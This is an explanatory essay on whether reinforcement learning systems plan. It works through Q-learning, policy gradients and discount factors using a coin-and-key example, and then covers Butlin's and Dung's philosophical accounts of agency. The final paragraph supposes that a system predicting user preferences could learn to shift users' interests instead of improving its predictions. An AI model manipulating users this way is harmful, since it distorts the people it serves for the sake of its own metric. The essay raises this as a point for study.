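# Planning in learned systems: dependent decisions and sensitivity to instrumental value

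## Sequential decisions, reward and instrumental value

Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. Someone who wants bread in the evening might walk to the shop for flour without wanting the walk, or perhaps even much wanting the flour, for its own sake. Many machines behave in ways that look similar, and some of them learned to do so in training rather than following steps written by a programmer. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such learned systems plan, and about what in their training would make them do so. Much of the vocabulary in this discussion comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can improve its behaviour by acting and collecting rewards.

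### A coin, a key and a box

Suppose a system can start by taking a coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or by fetching a key, which gives no reward. Once it has the key, it can open a box for a reward of 10 or drop the key for no reward.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Take the coin | 1 | The episode ends |
| At the start | Fetch the key | 0 | The system holds the key |
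| Holding the key | Open the box | 10 | The episode ends |
| Holding the key | Drop the key | 0 | The episode ends |

A *state* is the situation the system faces, and this example has two, not counting the end. An *action* is what the system does in a state. A *transition* takes the system from one state to the next, and each transition comes with a number, the *reward*. One run from start to end is an *episode*. The system's *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action. With two states and two actions in each, there are four policies that don't involve chance.

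A system that considers only the reward for its next action compares 1 with 0 and takes the coin. A system that considers the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, compares 1 with 10 and fetches the key. The return usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward by a *discount factor*, γ (gamma), for each step of delay. This factor is a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, the box counts for 9 from where the system starts, still far more than the coin. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto (2018) call such a system "myopic" in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. Poole and Mackworth, in *Planning Horizon*, use the same word for a system that looks only one time step ahead. They contrast it with a dog that runs to its owner when called in order to get a later reward, though the dog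 presumably wouldn't act for a reward months away.

The two decisions about the key depend on each other. The system must fetch the key before it can choose whether to open the box, and it has no reason to fetch the key unless it is going to open the box. A policy of fetching the key and then dropping it earns 0, which is worse than taking the coin. If the system opened the box half the time and otherwise dropped the key, fetching would earn 5 on average, ignoring the discount. If it opened the box less than one time in ten, it would do better to take the coin. The key's value therefore depends on what the system will do with it. Decisions are *temporally dependent* when an earlier choice changes which later choices are possible or worth making.

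### Slot machines

In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout. The player wants the largest total payout, so cumulative reward matters here too. But pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, so the player faces the same choice each time. Degenne, in *Bandit tools for Reinforcement Learning*, describes a bandit problem as a decision process with only one state. Lattimore, in *Multi-Armed Bandits Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describes bandits as reinforcement learning without "controlled" state.

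The word "controlled" covers a variant in which the situation changes from round to round. For example, a website has to pick an advertisement for each new visitor. Visitors differ, but the advertisement one visitor sees doesn't affect who arrives next. Once the best advertisement for each kind of visitor is known, the website gets the best total by treating each visitor separately. More generally, Sutton and Barto note that if actions influenced only the immediate reward, a myopic system would maximise the whole return by maximising each reward as it came.

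Pulls do depend on one another in one respect. Pulling an untried machine may earn little and still be worthwhile, because the player learns something that will help with later pulls. If the player's knowledge counts as part of the state, an exploratory pull looks much like fetching a key. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets bandit problems aside on the grounds that the state of the environment never changes, so doing well doesn't require exploiting the effects of one's outputs on later inputs. He is right that the machines don't change, but perhaps gives too little weight to changes in the player's knowledge. His verdict seems fair for a simple learner that keeps a running average for each machine and usually pulls the lever with the highest one.

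### What an earlier choice can change

The standard formalism for problems like the coin and the key is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the new state s′ and the reward r. In the coin-and-key world every such probability is 0 or 1.

Sutton and Barto give an example involving chance, in which a robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, return to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching sometimes runs a high battery down to low or a low battery flat. If the battery goes flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Recharging earns a reward of 0, so a robot that considered only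 its next reward would never recharge, as long as waiting brings in any cans at all. A full battery, like the key, is valuable only because of what it lets the robot do next.

The function p depends only on the present state and action. This is the *Markov property*. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state description, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose there were two keys, one in a red drawer and one in a blue drawer, and only the key from the red drawer fitted the box. "Holding a key" would then be too coarse a state. It would have to be split into two states, one for each drawer, so that p again depended only on the present state and action.

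In a Markov decision process, an earlier choice affects later ones only through the state it produces. A system that fetched the key in order to open the box and a system that picked it up by accident face the same decision, and the same action is best for both. Neither needs an intention carried over from the earlier step or a memory of why it has the key. However, Sutton and Barto allow states to include memories of past sensations, and even to be "entirely mental", so a modeller who thinks intentions matter can include them in the state.

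### Final and instrumental value

An outcome has *final value* for a system if it is in itself valuable to the system. It has *instrumental value* if it is worth having because of what it makes possible later. In the example, the coin and the contents of the box have final value, and the key has only instrumental value.

Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, explains the matching distinction in computer science between reward and expected value. Reward stands for the intrinsic desirability of a state or action. Expected value is the discounted sum of future reward the system can expect from that state or action, given its policy. In her example, drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself and grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding has expected value for someone who is going on to make the coffee.

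A *value function* is an estimate of this expected return, either for a state or for an action in a state. It is not a measure of instrumental value alone, because it takes in the immediate reward as well. The expected return from an action comes apart like this:

value of an action = expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of the state it leads to

Opening the box gives an immediate reward of 10 and nothing follows, so all of its value is final. Fetching the key gives an immediate reward of 0, so all of its value is instrumental and comes from the state of holding the key. Many actions have both kinds of value. For example, a robot that finds a can on the way to its charger gets a reward and a better position at once.

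A designer who confuses reward with instrumental value can produce a system that pursues the wrong goal. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning. A designer might also want to reward capturing pieces, since it generally helps the program win. That reward would give final value to something meant to have only instrumental value, and the program might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

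Equating reward with final value is a contested convention. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal among the dogmas of their field. In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx describes a further difficulty in the case of people and animals. Whatever plays the part of reward in us should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be what we are fundamentally trying to achieve, and these requirements are in tension. The problem doesn't arise for the coin and the box, because their values are stipulated. It does arise for a real trained system, because knowing that training rewarded an outcome isn't enough to tell whether the system values it.

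### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

Many of the systems that people argue about are *neural networks*. A neural network has many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength (the *weight*) of the connection it came through, combines the results and passes a number on. The input might be the pixels of a picture and the output a probability for each of several labels. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to make the outputs better by some measure.

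In *supervised learning*, the training process has the correct output for every input. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. For each image, the network assigns a probability to every category. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the weights to make that label more likely. Nothing the network does affects which image it receives next.

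In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a reward and a new state, but nobody supplies the correct output. Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a network that reached human-level performance on Atari video games by learning from the pixels on the screen and the score. After each button press, the training process uses the change in score as feedback. This change is often zero, even if the press was necessary to reach the part of the game where points can be scored. DQN's outputs also help to determine its next inputs, since moving the player left, for example, changes the next screen.

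Either supervised learning or reinforcement learning could produce a system that fetches the key. A supervised trainer would label the starting state with the answer "fetch the key" and wouldn't need to mention the box. A reinforcement learning system would have to learn the key's value from its own attempts, even though the immediate reward for fetching it is always 0.

### Three claims about planning

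In his paper on agency, Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't. The difference, he says, is *sensitivity to instrumental value*. A learning process has this sensitivity if it uses information about how outputs affect later inputs and works to improve results over whole episodes of interaction. Leonard Dung, another philosopher, turned this into an account of planning. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), Dung treats planning as one of five dimensions of agency, adopts Chan and colleagues' definition of it in terms of temporally dependent decisions and long horizons, and makes three claims.

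1. Planning needs sensitivity to instrumental value. A system that valued outcomes only for themselves would never begin a plan whose opening step pays nothing, and would take the coin every time.

2. The sensitivity must be learned. Butlin mentions a robot that a programmer has set up to move efficiently through one particular maze. Its turns make sense only because of where they lead, but the robot has learned none of them. Dung's reason for excluding such cases is that planning contributes to agency only where there is some flexibility. Strictly, this is a claim about which planning counts towards agency, and someone could accept it and still say that the maze robot plans.

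3. Training on cumulative reward supplies the sensitivity. Reinforcement learning favours the behaviour with the greatest total reward, so a system comes to pass up the largest reward within reach when doing so opens the way to more. Dung concludes that reinforcement learning systems have at least a minimal capacity to plan. That would include DQN, which, as Butlin himself points out, does little reasoning about what to do at the moment of acting.

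Two rival views set other requirements for planning. On one, a system plans only if it uses a model of its environment to predict the results of its possible actions before it acts. On the other, planning means making later choices in advance, so a planner who goes to fetch the key has already decided to open the box.

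## How reinforcement learning credits an early choice with a later reward

Dung's claim that training on cumulative reward makes a system sensitive to instrumental value depends on the learning process being able to trace a reward back to the choices that led to it. In the coin-and-key world, the process must link the reward of 10 from the box to the earlier choice to fetch the key, which earns no reward itself. Computer scientists call this problem *credit assignment*.

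### One result, many decisions

Minsky (1961) gave the classic statement of this problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but the player makes many decisions along the way, and we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. If a million decisions went into a win, we could give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this worked only where the decisions contributed more or less independently. Fetching a key and then opening a box with it are not independent.

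Minsky's example of failure was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs, each 64 instructions long. Whenever one of these programs worked, the learning process strengthened every instruction in it. It solved some very simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than random guessing. Minsky attributed this to credit assignment. Instructions work in groups, so crediting them one at a time helps little.

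As one remedy, Minsky favoured breaking the task into parts and rewarding the subgoals. He also described a machine with an extra unit that learns which situations tend to come before a reward, then gives out rewards of its own when they occur. Such a machine might learn to treat the key as a reward. He warned that its values could then drift away from anything useful.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists more recent versions of the difficulty. Feedback is often late and noisy, so a lucky result can look like the result of a good decision. Some actions also have no influence on the outcome. Suppose the system has the key and must walk down a corridor to the box, keeping to the left or the right. Both actions have a high expected return, because the box lies ahead either way, but neither deserves credit for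 it. Comparing an action with its alternatives helps, since left and right have the same expected return, while the key and the coin have very different ones. Still, Pignatelli and colleagues think the field has not settled what distinguishes credit from other measures of an action's influence.

### Bellman's equation

The obvious way to find the value of an early action is to list everything that could follow it. With two actions at each step, though, a task of 20 steps already has about a million possible sequences. The mathematician Richard Bellman's way round this was to define the value of each state in terms of the value of the next one:

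v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

Here v(s) is the value of state s under some fixed policy, r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The value of s′ already includes the rewards that come after it, so there is no need to look more than one step ahead.

The equation has a second form for a system that always chooses the best action. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on:

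Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

The "max" term is the highest value among the actions a′ available in the next state. In the example, opening the box is worth 10 and dropping the key is worth 0, so the best action with the key in hand is worth 10. With γ at 0.9, fetching the key is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

That calculation worked backwards from the end. Another method starts from arbitrary guesses and repeatedly applies the equation to all of them. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the guesses approach the true values. Both methods require knowing in advance which states and rewards follow from which actions.

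### Q-learning, worked through

*Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989 and which DQN uses to play Atari games, estimates the same values from experience alone. After every action it makes one small correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

- s, a, r, s′ and γ mean the same as in Bellman's equation.
- Q(s, a) is the current estimate of what taking a in s is worth. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces it.
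- max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate for any action a′ available in the new state, or 0 if the episode is over.
- α (alpha) is the *learning rate*, a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the estimate moves half of the way towards its new target.

The quantity in square brackets, the *temporal-difference error*, is the difference between the system's estimate before acting and a better-informed estimate one step later. Haas illustrates this with a weather forecast. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60%. A temporal-difference method corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday, on the assumption that Tuesday's is probably better, rather than waiting until Saturday to see whether it rains.

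In this example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, every estimate starts at 0, and the system fetches the key and then opens the box on each pass. On the first pass, fetching the key brings no reward and leads to a state where every estimate is 0, so the error is 0 and the estimate for fetching the key stays at 0. Opening the box brings a reward of 10, so the error is 10 and the estimate for opening the box rises by half the error, to 5. On the second pass, fetching the key leads to a state whose best action has an estimate of 5, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and the estimate for fetching the key rises by half the error, to 2.25.

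| After pass | Estimate for fetching the key | Estimate for opening the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 8.90 | 9.99 |

After the second pass, the estimate for fetching the key is higher than the coin's value of 1, even though fetching the key has never itself brought a reward. Butlin relies on this step when he argues that reinforcement learning leads systems to choose actions for the sake of later rewards. The estimate rises only because of the term with γ. If γ were 0, it would stay at 0 no matter how much was in the box.

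The estimate for fetching the key also continues to depend on the estimate for opening the box. Suppose someone empties the box after the third pass, and the system keeps fetching the key and opening the box as before. On the fourth pass the estimate for fetching the key still rises, to 6.19, because it is updated from an estimate for the box that is now out of date. It then falls, and after the ninth pass, the sixth with the box empty, it is 0.81 and below the value of the coin for the first time. Q-learning lowers the estimate this far because fetching the key earns no reward of its own.

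The example forced the system to fetch the key, but a system choosing by its own estimates might never do so. If it happened to take the coin first, the coin's estimate would rise to 0.5 while the others stayed at 0, and a system that always took the action with the highest estimate would take the coin forever. The usual remedy is to make some choices at random. If one choice in ten were random, the system would fetch the key in about one episode in 20, and at first it would open the box in only half of those. On average it would take around 40 episodes to open the box for the first time and another 20 to fetch the key again, at which point the key's estimate would exceed the coin's. Longer tasks need far more episodes. If a reward required ten choices in a row that each had a one-in-20 chance, random exploration would need about ten trillion episodes to find it once.

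Even after the system has found the reward, basic Q-learning moves credit back only one step per pass. In a chain of 20 actions with a reward at the end, the estimate for the first action doesn't change until the 20th pass.

 

Because of the "max" term, Q-learning values each action as if the best action will follow, but a system that is still exploring will sometimes drop the key. If it dropped the key half the time, Q-learning's estimate for fetching it would still approach 9, although the system would receive only 4.5 on average. A variant called *Sarsa* uses the estimate for the action the system takes next, so its estimate would hover around 4.5. Sarsa's estimate is the better forecast if the system keeps dropping the key, while Q-learning's better shows what the system could achieve if it stopped.

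### Learning from whole episodes

*Monte Carlo* methods wait until the episode ends, then estimate each action's value as the average of the returns that have followed it. When the system fetches the key and opens the box, the return from fetching is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so fetching the key gets full credit after one pass. If the method moved its estimates halfway each time, as in the Q-learning example, the estimate for fetching the key would be 4.5, 6.75 and 7.88 after the first three passes, compared with 0, 2.25 and 4.5 for Q-learning. *Monte Carlo control* alternates between estimating values this way and shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, while keeping some exploration.

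*Policy gradient* methods can do without estimates of value altogether. The policy gives each action a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities directly. After an episode, the simplest version makes this change for each action the system took:

θ ← θ + α G ∇ ln π(a | s)

θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. G is the return that followed the action, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to action a in state s. The expression ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction in which a small change to θ most increases the logarithm of that probability. So the update makes the action more likely, and the size of the push is proportional to the return. (This version ignores an extra discount that some treatments apply to later steps.)

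Suppose θ is a single number, the system's preference for the key over the coin, and the probability of fetching the key is 1/(1 + e^−θ). With θ at 0, the probability is 0.5. Let α be 0.1. If the system fetches the key and opens the box, G is 9, θ rises to 0.45 and the probability of fetching the key next time rises to 0.61. If it takes the coin, G is 1 and the probability of fetching the key falls to 0.49. If it fetches the key and drops it, G is 0 and θ does not change. Taking the coin also makes the system more likely to take it again, but by much less, and over many episodes the system comes to prefer the key as long as it opens the box often enough.

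A policy trained this way can learn to fetch the key because of what the key leads to, without containing any number for the key's value. This fits Butlin's definition, which concerns the learning process and doesn't require the finished system to represent instrumental value.

### Bias and variance

These methods produce different kinds of error. An estimate has *bias* if it is wrong on average, and high *variance* if it changes a lot from one sample to the next.

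Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased when they average returns from the policy being assessed, because they use the rewards actually received, but their variance can be high. If the box held 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, each return from fetching the key would be either 18 or 0, although the average would be 9. In a longer task, the return for the first step would include random variation from every later step. Basic policy gradient methods have the same problem because they use the same returns.

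Policy gradient methods can reduce the variance by subtracting a *baseline*, such as the average return from that state, from the return before each update. With both choices in the example at 50%, the average return is 2.75. Taking the coin returns less than this, so the update makes it less likely. Fetching the key and then dropping it also returns less, so the update makes fetching the key less likely, even though the mistake was dropping it. Such errors cancel out only over many episodes.

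Each Q-learning update depends on the random outcome of only one step, so it has less variance. But it also has bias, because it relies on another estimate that may be wrong. On the first pass, the estimate for fetching the key stayed at 0 because the estimate for opening the box was still 0 when the system picked up the key.

Relying on other estimates can help when there isn't much data. Suppose the system has held the key in ten episodes and opened the box in eight of them. It found the key under a doormat in only one of the ten, and that time it happened to drop it. A Monte Carlo method would estimate the value of looking under the doormat as 0. A temporal-difference method would use the average value of holding the key, which is 8, and estimate 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. This is much more sensible if where the key was found doesn't affect whether it opens the box. If the doormat key didn't fit the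 box, and the state description left out where the key came from, the Monte Carlo estimate would be better. Temporal-difference methods therefore benefit more than Monte Carlo methods from the Markov property, but they also lose more when it fails.

Many methods fall in between. The TD(λ) family has a setting, λ (lambda), that runs from 0 (rely on the next estimate) to 1 (use the whole return). *Actor–critic* methods use policy gradient to train a policy (the actor) and also train a value function (the critic), whose estimates replace some or all of the return.

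### How far the discount factor reaches

The discount factor γ determines how late a reward can come and still affect a choice. A reward of 10 that arrives n steps after the choice counts for 10 × γⁿ, so it beats an immediate reward of 1 when that value is above 1.

| Discount factor γ | Longest delay at which 10 beats an immediate 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 steps |
| 0.9 | 21 steps |
| 0.99 | 229 steps |
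| 0.999 | 2,301 steps |

At γ = 0.9, increasing the reward in the box tenfold, to 100, only about doubles the longest delay at which it beats the coin, to 43 steps. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that delay by more than ten.

*Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) cites several studies suggesting that problems with large discount factors (γ close to 1) are generally harder to solve. One possible reason it gives is that the value functions become more complex, since they must account for more of what might happen later. Another is that the gaps between the values of different actions can collapse. Suppose the system can waste a step before fetching the key. At γ = 0.9, fetching it at once is worth 9 and wasting a step first is worth 8.1, a gap of 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the values are 9.9 and 9.8. A neural network whose estimates were off by 0.2 would still rank the first pair correctly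 but could easily misrank the second.

Raising γ also increases noise. If every step of an endless task gave a reward with the same variance, independent of the others, the variance of the return would be about five times that of a single reward at γ = 0.9 and about 50 times at γ = 0.99. Errors also take longer to shrink. Each round of applying Bellman's equation is guaranteed only to reduce the largest error to at most γ times its size, so reducing it to 1% of its original size could take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

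For these reasons, engineers sometimes train with a lower γ than the task calls for. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied why this can improve results when data are limited. They proved that, for several temporal-difference methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a *regularization* term, a penalty that discourages a learning system from fitting its estimates too closely to its training data. In their experiments, the benefit depended strongly on properties of the data, such as their amount and distribution. Engineers can also start with a low γ and raise it during training, so that the system learns about near rewards before distant ones. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports experiments in which this showed potential to improve learning, and connects the benefit to the instability of neural networks.

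*Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* also points out that the best policy for a small discount factor can be very poor when judged by a large one. A system trained to the optimum at γ = 0.9 would take the coin over a box 22 steps away, even in an episode of 1,000 steps. Both this system and one trained at γ = 0.999 count as trained on cumulative reward. If such training makes a system sensitive to instrumental value, as Dung thinks, the degree of sensitivity seems to depend on γ, which the engineer may have chosen just to keep the training stable.

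### Keeping track of when rewards arrive

A single discounted sum doesn't record when its rewards are due. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 in ten steps has the same value as an immediate reward of about 3.5. This matters if circumstances change. Suppose the system has learned that fetching the key is worth 9, and then finds that the next episode will end after one action. It should take the coin, but the value 9 doesn't indicate that the box is two actions away.

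Researchers at Indiana University are developing models that keep expected rewards on a timeline of future steps. For fetching the key, such a timeline would show 0 for the first action and 10 for the second. With a deadline of one action, the system could ignore the 10 and take the coin. It could also apply a different discount factor to the same timeline without learning the task again. Based on data from humans, the researchers make the timeline detailed for the near future and coarser further out, so it can cover long delays. The group illustrates the method with videos of a game, so it's hard to judge how well it would do on more demanding tasks.

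A set of ordinary value estimates, each with its own discount factor, can also preserve some information about when rewards arrive. A single reward of 10 due in ten steps has a value of 3.49 at γ = 0.9 and 9.04 at γ = 0.99. One can calculate the delay from the ratio of these values, though not from either value alone, and then use the delay to calculate the size of the reward. Distinguishing several rewards at different times would require more discount factors.

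### Dopamine

Brains may use something like the temporal-difference error. Haas credits Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) with finding such a signal in dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release dopamine, which respond when things turn out better or worse than the animal expected. *Heads for learning, tails for memory*, a review, cites an experiment in which artificially activating the dopamine system while an animal met a stimulus could make it associate the stimulus with reward, which suggests that the signal drives learning. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps in which monkeys' dopamine neurons closely tracked the error in predicting the sum of future rewards. Later work suggests that these neurons may not all signal the same error. In *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, a discount factor of 0.66 best explained the activity of one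 monkey neuron, while another in a different part of the midbrain fitted a factor of 0, as if only the immediate reward counted. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found a range of discount factors in mice. A neuron's factor in one task correlated with its factor in another, so they suggest that it is a property of the cell. They think this variety could help explain why people and animals often don't discount at the constant rate per step that the standard formula uses. A model by Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, predicts that individual dopamine neurons also carry errors more for some rewards, such as food or water, than for others. This would let a thirsty animal give more weight to water without having to relearn where it is.

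## The view that learned sensitivity to instrumental value is enough for planning

Butlin introduced sensitivity to instrumental value to explain which systems are agents. Dung used it to explain which systems plan, and he took his definition of planning from a paper on the harm that AI systems might do. The view that a learned sensitivity is enough for planning combines these ideas, which don't fit together perfectly.

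### The definition of planning

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted researchers to anticipate harms instead of reacting to them. They were arguing against the idea that developers fully control what their systems do. They didn't try to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They listed four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

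- *Underspecification*: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far someone has designed or trained it to make temporally dependent decisions "to achieve a goal and/or make predictions over a long time horizon".

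Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write up the notes, while a more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic.

Dung adopted the definition of long-term planning with one word changed. He treats planning as one of five dimensions of agency, along with goal-directedness, autonomy (working without outside intervention), efficacy (affecting the world directly) and intentionality (acting for reasons). He connects planning with agency because it frees a system from its immediate situation. The further ahead a system can plan, the higher it scores on planning. He places any system with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value at the bottom of the scale, and he expects all mammals and many other animals to have this minimal planning.

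*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) uses Dung's five dimensions to explain what agency could mean for AI in medicine. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) groups him with others who treat agency as a spectrum, but argues that the computational side of AI agents isn't enough to understand them, because they also influence one another.

### Butlin's instrumental view

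Butlin began with the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action is behaviour governed by thought and that learning has to establish the connection between the two. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets, finds that they taste good and learns to eat them. Some state of its visual system occurs when red pellets are in view. That state comes to cause pecking, partly because it correlates with the presence of red pellets. For Dretske, the pecking is then an action.

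Butlin objects that AlexNet, the image classifier, would also pass this test. Training gives it a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and the pattern comes to cause the answer "panda" because of that correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue a goal. It has a function that it can perform well or badly, but that isn't enough for pursuing a goal, since a heart has such a function too.

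He therefore proposes the *instrumental view*, on which something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs vary selectively with its inputs, and they do so because of a process that includes learning.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about "input-output-input contingencies" influences it, and its function is to promote a specific kind of feedback over episodes of interaction with the environment.

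An input-output-input contingency is a fact about what leads to what, such as the fact that fetching the key at the start of the coin-and-key world leads to holding the key. The feedback is the reward. Both conditions concern the same process, so a system that learned one thing and behaved instrumentally for some unrelated reason would not qualify.

| System | What it learns | How later results affect what it does | Agent? |
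|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Labels for images | They don't | No |
| DQN | Values of actions in a video game | Learning passes credit back to earlier actions | Yes |
| R-Max | Which states and rewards to expect | It searches forward through what it has learned | Yes |
| Monte Carlo control | Average returns from actions | They enter the totals that it averages | Yes |
| Bandit solver | Average payouts of levers | Its choices don't change the machines | Not generally |
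| Planner with a supplied model | Nothing | It searches forward through the programmer's model | No |

AlexNet fails the second condition because its answers don't affect which images come next. Even if they did, its training wouldn't take that effect into account. For example, if answering "panda" always made the next picture easier, AlexNet still wouldn't learn to answer "panda" in order to get easier pictures.

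DQN, the Atari player, meets this standard because Q-learning gives early actions credit for later rewards, but it doesn't meet it from the start. Butlin thinks that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. A Q-learning system first fetches the key by chance, and after a couple of runs through the task it fetches the key because doing so has led to the box.

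R-Max reaches the same choice in another way. It keeps one table of the states it expects to follow from each action and another of the expected rewards. To choose an action, it calculates the total reward from every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed number of steps, then takes the first action in the best sequence. If it looked two steps ahead in the coin-and-key world, it would find a sequence worth 10 and fetch the key. If it looked only one step ahead, it would take the coin, even with the same tables. Its sensitivity to instrumental value therefore depends on how far it searches, much as a Q-learning system's depends on the discount factor.

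Monte Carlo control is a less obvious case, because it averages whole returns and never uses the fact that fetching the key led to holding it. Butlin still counts it as sensitive to instrumental value, because where an action leads affects the total reward, which affects what the system learns.

That reasoning seems to admit some very crude learners. Suppose a system tried each of the four policies in the coin-and-key world for one episode and kept the one that earned the most. It would fetch the key from then on, and here too what the key leads to would have influenced the result. According to Sorbonne Université's teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin restated his criterion in 2024 to exclude one-off lucky changes that don't reflect a systematic capacity to learn. But trying every policy isn't luck, because it would work in any world this small and predictable, although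 it would be impractical in a long task. So the crude learner probably meets the condition, which is easier to satisfy than it sounds.

Butlin generally denies that bandit solvers are agents, although they too try to maximise cumulative reward. This matters for Dung, who relies on cumulative reward to supply sensitivity to instrumental value. Cumulative reward can't be sufficient by itself. The system's actions must also change the situations it will face later, and training must credit the actions for those changes. The same Q-learning program could be trained on a row of slot machines or in the coin-and-key world, but it would learn to act for the sake of a later opportunity only in the coin-and-key world.

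Even this verdict depends on what counts as part of the system. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), which draws on Dretske among others, argues that we can only judge whether something has agency relative to a frame, such as a chosen boundary between the system and its environment. That boundary determines whether a bandit solver's records of past payouts are part of the situation it faces, and so whether an exploratory pull resembles fetching a key.

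### The case for the view

AlexNet and DQN are both neural networks that take in pixels, and neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Butlin argues that they are hard to distinguish on an account of action based on what happens at that moment. Sensitivity to instrumental value distinguishes them because it depends on why each network came to produce its outputs. This distinction also fits ordinary usage. Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people don't typically consider systems for recognising images or predicting protein structures to be agents, since these systems only predict and categorise.

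The view also explains several methods in the same way. Q-learning passes credit back from the box to the key, while R-Max works forward from the key to the box. In both cases, the system fetches the key because of the box. Similarly, two commuters might leave home early to catch a train, one because she has just checked the timetable and the other because she has learned from years of missed trains. Since they leave early for the same purpose, a theory of planning should arguably cover both, even if some would say that only the first has a plan.

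Another advantage of this view is that it allows planning to come in degrees. Dung can place a two-step task and a months-long project on the same scale, without having to find where simple learning turns into planning. He expects coherent long-term plans to accompany general intelligence in both animals and AI systems.

But length may not be the best measure. A system trained with a discount factor of 0.99 could pass up the coin for a box that opened by itself 200 steps later. That choice would have a long horizon but involve only one decision. A puzzle that needs 20 moves in the right order has a much shorter horizon but seems to require more planning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that the crucial characteristic is a goal's complexity, regardless of how long the goal takes to achieve. Complexity can include the number of steps, how the goal breaks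 down into subgoals, the constraints on reaching it and whether the system has to satisfy several criteria at once. Dung could incorporate some of this, since his definition already mentions decisions that depend on one another, but he would then need more than a single scale of length.

### Whether a weather forecaster plans

The definition of planning from Chan and colleagues can be read in two ways, which differ on whether a program that forecasts the weather ten days ahead is planning. On the first reading, a system plans if it makes either temporally dependent decisions or long-range predictions, so the forecaster plans. On the second, a system must make temporally dependent decisions, and prediction is only one of the purposes those decisions can serve. The forecaster may calculate Wednesday's weather from its forecast for Tuesday, but it's a stretch to call that a decision, so on this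 reading it probably doesn't plan.

The first reading is only a small problem for their project. A forecaster would have one of the four characteristics to some degree, and they don't say that this would make it an agent. They also have a reason to monitor predictive systems. Unlike a weather forecaster, which can't change the weather, a system that predicts what users like might learn to shift their interests instead of improving its predictions, depending on how engineers train it. Its outputs would then affect its later inputs, and it might learn to use this much as another system learns to fetch the key.

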